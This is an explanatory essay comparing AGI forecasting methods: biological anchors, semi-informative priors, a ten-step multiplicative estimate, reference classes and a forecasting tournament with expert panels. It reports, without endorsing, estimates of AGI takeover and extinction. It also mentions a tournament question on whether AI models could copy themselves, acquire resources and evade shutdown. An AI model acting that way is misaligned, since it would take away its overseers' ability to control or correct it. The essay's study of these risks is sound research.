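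Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject and that readers might well adjust in the other direction.

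A halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, or 0.75 doublings. Cotra roughly halved this rate from her source, to about 0.4 doublings a year, while the newer estimate is 1.6, about twice the source's rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the gap between the source and the newer estimate to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the obvious gains.

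The next table continues the illustration that starts from 10^27 operations. It omits Cotra's limits on spending, prices and efficiency, which would delay the later dates.

| Operations needed | Wait at 2.5-fold growth | Wait at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^32 (short horizon) | 13 years | 5 years |
| 3 × 10^34 (medium horizon) | 19 years | 7 years |
| 10^37 (long horizon) | 25 years | 10 years |
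| 10^41 (evolution) | 35 years | 14 years |

Replacing the medium-horizon anchor with the evolution anchor makes the task about three million times larger but adds only 16 years to the forecast at the slower growth rate. Faster growth brings the medium-horizon date forward by 12 years and the evolution date by 21. Cotra's report focused on the anchors, which were harder to estimate, although the growth rates mattered at least as much. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the 2023 extension, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

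The 2030 date is unconfirmed, since no such system exists yet and Epoch AI's figures include projections for the next few years. The rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, roughly a three- to fourfold gain in efficiency each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls, and includes improvements made after the main training run. The frontier may advance at a different rate, so putting 60 into Cotra's model would probably be a mistake. Still, the spread of estimates is reason to put little trust in the model's date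 to within a few years.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected within two years of the report that Cotra used single values for the price trend and for algorithmic progress. Cotra represented the uncertainty about the anchors in detail but left most of the uncertainty about growth out of the final distribution. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast in AI circles. The post's claim that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible is too strong as a description of expert opinion, because in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave a median of 2050 for AGI, under a demanding definition.

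### Whether the anchors constrain anything

In 2021, Yudkowsky made the more basic criticism that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, is a poor guide to how much an AI would need, because that depends on how the AI works. He expected the decisive advance to be a new approach, which a forecast that assumes steady algorithmic improvement could not represent. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and extrapolating the efficiency of earlier machines would not have predicted this.

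He also used this argument to defend an earlier date. If the existing approach would succeed only in the 2050s, many talented people would spend the decades before then looking for a better one, and would probably find it. Cotra partly agreed. She thought her model underestimated the probability of transformative AI in the long run, since researchers would find routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020, but overestimated it in the short run, because regulation and other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays.

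The anchors do look weak as measurements. They differ by a factor of 10^13, and Cotra chose the weights herself. Her treatment of the lifetime anchor also supports Yudkowsky's point. She raised the biological figure because it conflicted with what existing AI could do, so the resulting estimate depended partly on her knowledge of AI.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised with him but still defends the method as a way to limit the range of reasonable dates. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the year in which it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This answers Yudkowsky's second argument fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of the median, which funders and other readers were likely to treat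 as a best guess. The upper limit also holds only if a large enough model would work at all.

By 2026 no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared. The nearest candidate was a type of model, introduced around 2024, that does much more computation while answering a question, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this change as too small to count. Developers made most of their progress by scaling up, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky was right that her date was probably too late, but so far this is because the existing approach improved faster than she expected.

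It is harder to judge whether the anchors themselves were good. Models now handle most tasks that take people seconds, so the shortest horizons look insufficient, and few jobs require a plan that lasts for years. The most plausible anchor is therefore near the middle of Cotra's range, and using it alone hardly changes the result. The post leaves open whether the averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. The table above suggests instead that, with fast enough growth, almost any set of anchors gives dates within about a decade of each other.

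### Counting years of failure

To avoid estimating what AGI would require, Davidson asked readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. This person receives only yearly reports on how much effort is going into the field and whether AGI exists yet, and so knows nothing about ChatGPT or any other sign of how close researchers are. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

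The model treats each year as a trial with the same chance of producing AGI, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report. Nobody knows that chance, so a forecaster starts with a guess and lowers it after every failure. Under a rule devised by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* failures and no successes. There were 64 failures up to 2020, so the chance for 2021 would be 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be about 20%.

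Laplace's rule is unsuitable here because it starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson therefore set the first-year chance to a lower value, 1/*N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year becomes 1/(*N* + *n*).

With *N* = 300 and 64 failures, the chance is 1/364 for 2021, 1/365 for 2022 and so on, down to 1/379 for 2036. The probability of failing in all 16 years is

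363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because every other number cancels. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2%.

The 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because anyone who started with such low expectations would not be surprised by six decades without success. The initial guess matters far more. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 8.9% by 2036, while 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Past failure alone therefore cannot justify a probability well below 4%. Someone who holds that view must also think that, before research began, AGI already looked likely to take many centuries.

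Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. Since this list leaves out failures, he reduced the implied chance to 25% within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1 in 300. A famous mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested an upper limit of 1 in 130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

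One could argue for starting the count long before 1956, because people have wanted to automate their work since the earliest civilisations. Starting in 5000 BC with one trial a year lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 0.22%. But technology advanced much more slowly in the ancient world, so a year then should count for less. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate rose to about 3%.

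A constant annual chance is also unrealistic, since AGI may need several advances and was surely harder to build in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson tested versions that require up to 100 separate achievements but keep the same chance of AGI within the first century. These versions make early success less likely and later success more likely, which raises the 4.2% estimate to between 5% and 7%. They assume only that at least one achievement is still missing, so someone who knew that dozens were missing would give a lower figure.

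### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which the field doubles in size probably brings AGI closer than one in which it doesn't grow. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. American research and development as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year, and he treated this as the normal rate. He used the number of published papers, among other evidence, to estimate that AI research was growing by 11% a year.

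At that rate, each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 normal years. The 64 past years become about 159 failures, and the next 16 become about 40 trials. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth raises the probability because it increases both past failures and future trials but leaves the 299, which represents the initial doubt, unchanged.

He made a similar calculation for computing power, counting each 1% increase in the largest training run as a trial. Starting from $1 in 1956, he estimated that the largest run had grown by almost 18 factors of ten by 2020, when GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. In his higher scenario, a $100 billion training run and cheaper computing would together add another six factors of ten by 2036. This approach gave a probability of about 10%. He raised it to 15% by including versions that use Cotra's anchors,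 some of which start counting only when training runs reach a brain-like scale and so discard most past failures.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The figures are probabilities of AGI by 2036. The central combination gives 30% weight to each definition and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights for the failures so far. The same combination gives a probability of only 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

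### What the two methods could have warned of

Cotra's model gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036, and Davidson's gave AGI 8%. These are different events, and the version of Davidson's model based on computing power used Cotra's price data and spending forecast, so the rough agreement between the figures is not independent confirmation. The estimates for 2100 are much further apart, at 78% and 20%. In Cotra's model, affordable computing power eventually passes most of the anchors. Davidson's model has no threshold at which AGI is expected, and each further year of failure counts as evidence that AGI is harder to build.

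A government in 2021 could have concluded from either forecast that the possibility of AGI within 15 years was too large to ignore. Davidson's supported that conclusion even for someone who rejected every comparison between computers and brains. But it could not have shown that AGI was getting closer. If AGI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will include six more failures, and its probability for the following 16 years will fall from 4.22% to 4.16%. The result would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020. The versions that count researchers or computing power would change with the investment boom, but not with anything the resulting systems can do. Davidson acknowledged that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important, and offered his result as a starting point to adjust.

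Readers could have drawn a more specific warning from Cotra's model, because they could compare its growth rates with new data long before its median date. Correcting the algorithmic rate as better estimates appeared would have moved the forecast years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type now centre on the 2030s, but that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check its methods. Updating Cotra's inputs with new data can correct the date on which enough computing power becomes affordable, but cannot show that this much computing power will produce a transformative system. Some later forecasters have instead extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems complete.

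## The estimate that AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely

Cotra's model estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative system. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders considered what else would have to happen before such a system could change the world. They listed ten necessary steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

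### A demanding definition and ten steps

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set the cost at $25 or less for the equivalent of an hour of human work. An AI that outperformed people at every task would not qualify if it cost more than that to run, and neither would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. Their estimate is therefore compatible with enormous progress in AI by 2043.

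Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies develop and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
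| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Removing all of the last five steps would raise the estimate only to 1.1%. The steps on running costs, robots, and chips and power lower it much more. Their combined probability is 4.4%, and if all three were certain, the estimate would be 9%.

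The estimate gives its lowest probability to the condition that AGI becomes cheap enough to run. This depends on how much computation an AGI would need and how cheap computation becomes. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's estimate for a brain, and rents for $2 an hour. An AGI as efficient as a brain would already be cheap enough. One that needed a thousand times as much computation would cost $2,000 an hour, and if hardware became 1.5 times cheaper each year, the cost would fall to the required $25 in about 11 years. If it needed a hundred thousand times as much, the fall would take about 22 years, so starting from 2023 it would end after 2043. Better algorithms would shorten both periods.

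Chips and power are a separate step because one affordable AGI would not transform an economy. A billion systems using a kilowatt each would need a terawatt, nearly a third of the world's average electricity output. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, so companies would have to start on many of them well before 2043. Robots are necessary because "nearly all valuable tasks" includes nursing, construction and repairs.

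The 40% for fast learning is perhaps the least obvious figure. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders explained that the slow part is repeatedly putting a system to work, collecting data on how it does and training it on that data, rather than the training run itself. A system that needed years of such practice to learn each job might not master enough jobs by 2043, even if researchers invented the right algorithms in the 2030s.

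Much of the estimate's pessimism comes from its definition of transformative AGI. Counting only the chance that researchers invent the algorithms and the five risks of derailment, the same table gives about 23%. This figure is rough because the risks were estimated for a world close to transformative AGI. But a reader who cites the 0.4% as evidence that human-level AI is remote has probably misunderstood it.

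### How moderate doubts multiply

Ten probabilities of 58% multiply to about 0.4%, so someone who considered every step slightly more likely than not would get this result. Small changes to the probabilities of all the steps have a large combined effect.

| Change to the ten probabilities | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Add 10 percentage points to each, up to 100% | 2.3% |
| Make low running costs certain | 2.5% |
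| Halve the chance of failure at each step | 12% |
| Set every step to 90% | 35% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited this kind of test. They thought any result above 10% required unreasonably high probabilities, and that even 3% was unlikely. Halving every chance of failure means raising the probability of low enough running costs from 16% to 58%, and of fast learning from 40% to 70%. Neither figure is absurd, but a forecaster would have to be more optimistic than they were about every step at once. That would be natural if one underlying fact, such as how hard intelligence is to build, affected most of the steps, but a strange coincidence if they were unrelated.

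### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had criticised forecasts of this type years earlier. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recounts how the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by dividing the contest into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of passing each one. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who has passed five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance of passing the sixth should be well above 50%.

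Suppose a candidate in a six-stage contest has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance of being weak, in which case he passes each with 40% probability. Before the contest, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6, or 11%. If he passes the first five, his chance of passing the last is 87%.

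Multiplying the probabilities is therefore sound if each one assumes success at every earlier step, but people have trouble estimating such probabilities. Yudkowsky argues in *the multiple stage fallacy* that even people who know this rule find it hard to change their minds enough when they are only imagining the earlier successes. People also hesitate to call anything 98% likely. If they give ten nearly certain steps 90% each, they will conclude that the outcome is improbable. This leads to the suspicion, described in *multiple stage fallacy*, that anyone can make almost any proposition look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

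A step may also be optional. For example, if algorithms became far more efficient, existing factories might supply enough chips. Suppose this alternative has an independent 30% chance of working. The chance of having enough chips and power then rises from 46% to 1 − 0.54 × 0.70, or 62%, and the final result rises from 0.40% to 0.54%. One overlooked route makes little difference, so this objection would change the estimate much only if several steps had alternatives or one breakthrough made several steps easier.

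*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 5% chance, give a combined chance of about 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the combined chance is under 10%. A forecast does not become more accurate just because it lists routes instead of requirements.

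Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these criticisms in a passage on whether their framework is a trick. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a small number, but said they had chosen steps general enough to cover many routes to AGI. Their only restrictive assumption, they said, was that AGI by 2043 would run on conventional chips. They also said they had made the probabilities conditional. For instance, they assumed that a world approaching transformative AGI would build factories and power plants much faster than today's world, but would face a higher risk of war and regulation.

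The paper's better evidence is that the same framework gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, so the method can produce substantial probabilities when there is enough time. To reach 41%, the typical step needs a probability of about 91%, up from 58% for 2043. Much of the disagreement is about how much can happen in twenty years.

Critics also questioned particular steps. One commenter in the forum discussion *transformative agi by 2043 is less than 1 likely* asked what the 60% probability for algorithms covered. The argument for that figure drew on the many ways complicated projects fail, and later steps lowered the overall probability to account for failures of cost and speed. If the 60% already allowed for some of those failures, the calculation counted them twice.

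Another dispute was about whether AI would help complete the later steps. A defender of the estimate replied in the same discussion that an early AGI might take between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations to train, and that forecasters could not assume it would help build the computers needed to train it. They could assume help only from its predecessors, such as narrower AI or human-level AI that was too expensive for general use. This answers the charge of circular reasoning, but those predecessors could still be very useful. An AGI that cost $1,000 an hour would be too expensive to meet the definition, but companies might gladly pay that much for help designing chips or robots.

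### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even if every step looks reasonable, the framework could contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for small estimates. A calculation gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

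P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. That makes the overall probability just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to physics experiments and quotes a speaker who mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence on its own.

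Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Not all errors lead to retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, many of them from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues recommend judging the background theory, the specific model and the calculations separately.

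For the AGI estimate, anyone can check the multiplication. A reader might be 95% confident in the background theory about computation and brains, and 95% confident that the ten steps are a good model. That leaves about a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If AGI by 2043 would be 20% likely in that case, the overall probability is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.36% + 2% = 2.36%

or about 2.4%. Roughly 85% of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To keep the total below 1% with the same 20%, a reader must think that the chance of a flaw is no more than about 3%. That is a lot of confidence to place in a new method for forecasting an unprecedented technology.

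Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of 0.4% can fall by at most 0.4 percentage points and has far more room to rise. The same reasoning would lower a forecast of 99% and hardly change a moderate one, so it gives no general reason to expect AGI soon. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are wrong. Another ten-step estimate that relied on the same assumptions about computation would help much less.

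### Estimates from reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff avoids long chains of steps by looking at how often comparable events ended badly. He estimates the chance of human extinction from superhuman AGI and the share of human resources it might control. These figures concern the outcome of AGI, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute an estimate of when it will arrive.

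One of his reference classes is the appearance of a much more intelligent species. Depending on the cases counted, between 0% and 67% of other species died out as a result, with a weighted average of 6.7%. Another class is known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons, which carry an average risk of only about 0.005% over fifty years. For threatening inventions, he uses a rule much like Laplace's, in which the chance that the next invention causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) after *n* inventions that did not. Counting 81 earlier inventions gives 0.6%, but counting broad categories of invention gives about 6% because there are far fewer of them.

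Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest figure is almost 1,700 times the lowest, so this method depends on judgement at least as much as the ten steps do. Critics call the problem "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The species comparison gives the most reason for worry, while much less comes from the known threats or from superforecasters, who have tended to give low estimates of AI catastrophe.

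His range for the share of resources that AGI would control is narrower and higher, from 5% to 60%. A forecast of extinction alone would leave out this possibility, which seems much more likely on his evidence.

### The steps in 2026

AI software has improved more clearly since 2023 than anything else on the list. The best models now usually complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour, and the top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% at its release in March 2026 to over 60% that September. The paper's 60% probability for algorithms now looks low, though researchers still disagree about whether current methods can reach AGI.

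Prices have probably fallen a long way too. The yearly factors that Genewein and colleagues use, 1.5 for cheaper hardware and 3 for better algorithms, imply that the cost of a given capability falls about ninetyfold in three years. Developers have used part of this gain for models that compute longer before answering, and the factors describe training better than everyday use. Even so, the 16% estimate for running costs now seems too pessimistic. Raising it to 50% would increase the final result from 0.4% to 1.2%.

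The growth in chips and power is harder to judge. Four American companies planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, which is the kind of expansion this step requires, but local opposition has already stopped some data centres. That opposition is also weak evidence that the 30% risk of derailment by regulation was not too high.

Robot prices have fallen faster than robots' abilities have improved. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. Spread over 10,000 hours of work, the purchase price is $2 an hour. The hardware is therefore no longer the main expense, but the robot still cannot do most physical jobs without help.

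Fast learning has advanced mainly in fields where a computer can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. Sanders's loop of practice and retraining can run quickly in those fields, but it remains slow for work whose results take months to appear.

If a reader now gives 85% to algorithms, 50% to running costs and 60% to chips and power, and leaves the other seven steps unchanged, the result is 2.3%. Also raising fast learning to 70% and robots to 80% brings it to 5.4%. Three years of progress have made "less than 1%" hard to defend, but transformative AGI by 2043 remains unlikely for anyone who accepts the ten steps and still doubts that AI will learn physical and slow-feedback work in time.

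## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supplied all ten of their probabilities themselves. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, instead collected forecasts from experts and superforecasters, who argued about them for four months and could earn money for persuading each other. Both groups thought AGI would probably arrive by 2100, but even at the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'.

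### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, present Luisa Rodriguez's interview with one of the organisers, the economist Ezra Karger, who describes four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
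2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

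Organisers can check a forecast for 2024 fairly soon, but they cannot wait until 2100 to award prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had given this slow feedback as a reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. Bonuses went to people who predicted others well and wrote persuasive explanations. The method assumes that someone who has studied the evidence closely will know what other careful people are likely to conclude.

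The obvious weakness of reciprocal scoring is that members of a group can share a mistake and still predict each other's forecasts perfectly. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and had spent years discussing forecasts together. People with high scores also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Some evidence links good reciprocal scores to accuracy over short periods, but none yet links them to accuracy over decades.

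### Agreement about AGI and disagreement about extinction

For AGI, the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by a given date that it existed.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
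| Extinction caused by AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Only five AI experts answered the AGI question, though the medians for experts of all kinds were similar to theirs for 2050 and 2100. Another question defined advanced AI by a list of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. Hadshar gives median dates of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. The typical superforecaster's 90% range was 2035 to 2120.

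A survey after the tournament collected separate forecasts of whether AGI would arrive and whether extinction would follow. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 20% and 6%. Multiplying each group's two figures gives about 0.13% and 1.2%, a roughly ninefold gap, though medians do not multiply exactly. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what AGI would do, which contributes a factor of six, compared with 1.5 for disagreement about its arrival.

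Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a historical base rate, at about 0.004%. The experts were much more pessimistic about AI, which has no such record. Even so, superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks.

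Forecasts also varied widely around the median within each group. One team recorded that a few members expected AGI within a decade, while others pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters outside the tournament, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Samotsvety used a different definition, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, but neither seems enough to explain the gap.

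### Why argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

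Participants offered more practical explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and another had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Many other superforecasters assumed recent progress in AI was more of the hype that had led to disappointment before.

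To test whether lack of time was the main obstacle to agreement, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed strongly hold a longer discussion of AI alone. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged.

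They also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One candidate was whether an independent body such as METR would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance, so it added just 0.009 percentage points to their expected change.

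The two groups agreed on much despite their different headline figures. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included the death of half of humanity as well as extinction. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing.

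The sceptics' position is still somewhat puzzling. A constant annual risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would come to almost 3% by 2100, more than twenty times their estimate of 0.12% for that date. The broader definition of a bad outcome accounts for some of the difference. To explain the rest, they would have to believe that powerful AI will probably arrive this century but become dangerous mainly in later ones.

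### Scoring the early questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

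| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are far from independent, since faster progress than expected would raise all four scores together. It is fairer to treat them as a single surprise that the experts had considered two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence in the experts' favour, at about 65 to 1.

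The experts may also have been lucky in their optimism, since both groups overestimated progress in green technology and the experts did so by more. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat the rule either.

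The institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so the early results do not show whose extinction estimates to trust. The superforecasters' errors about benchmarks therefore do little to discredit their low estimate. Those errors suggest that AGI will come sooner than they thought, but when the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070, they still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

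More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Experts put the probability of this at 9%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one.

### Why very small probabilities are hard to elicit and score

That asymmetry is much worse for extinction, which would leave no one to compare the forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100 without AI causing human extinction, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.62% probability and the experts 97%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups should then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

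Ordinary scoring rules give little reward for getting a small probability right. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. For an event that does not occur, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Forecasting 60% instead of 70% for an event that does occur worsens the score by 0.07, about 700 times the difference between those two scores. Participants who want to win therefore have more reason to work on ordinary questions, such as elections, than on refining small probabilities.

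Testing forecasters on rare events would help, but it takes many events. Suppose one person gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none happens. That outcome is about 15 times as likely if the second person is right (74%) as if the first is (5%). But events with a 0.1% chance do sometimes happen, so keeping the risk of a wrong verdict below 5%, whichever forecaster is right, takes about 630 events. Karger says most research on forecasting has avoided the problem by using questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%.

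The format of a question can affect an estimate more than the forecaster's knowledge does. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that a percentage scale draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large would still multiply an estimate by a thousand, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ only by a factor of eight.

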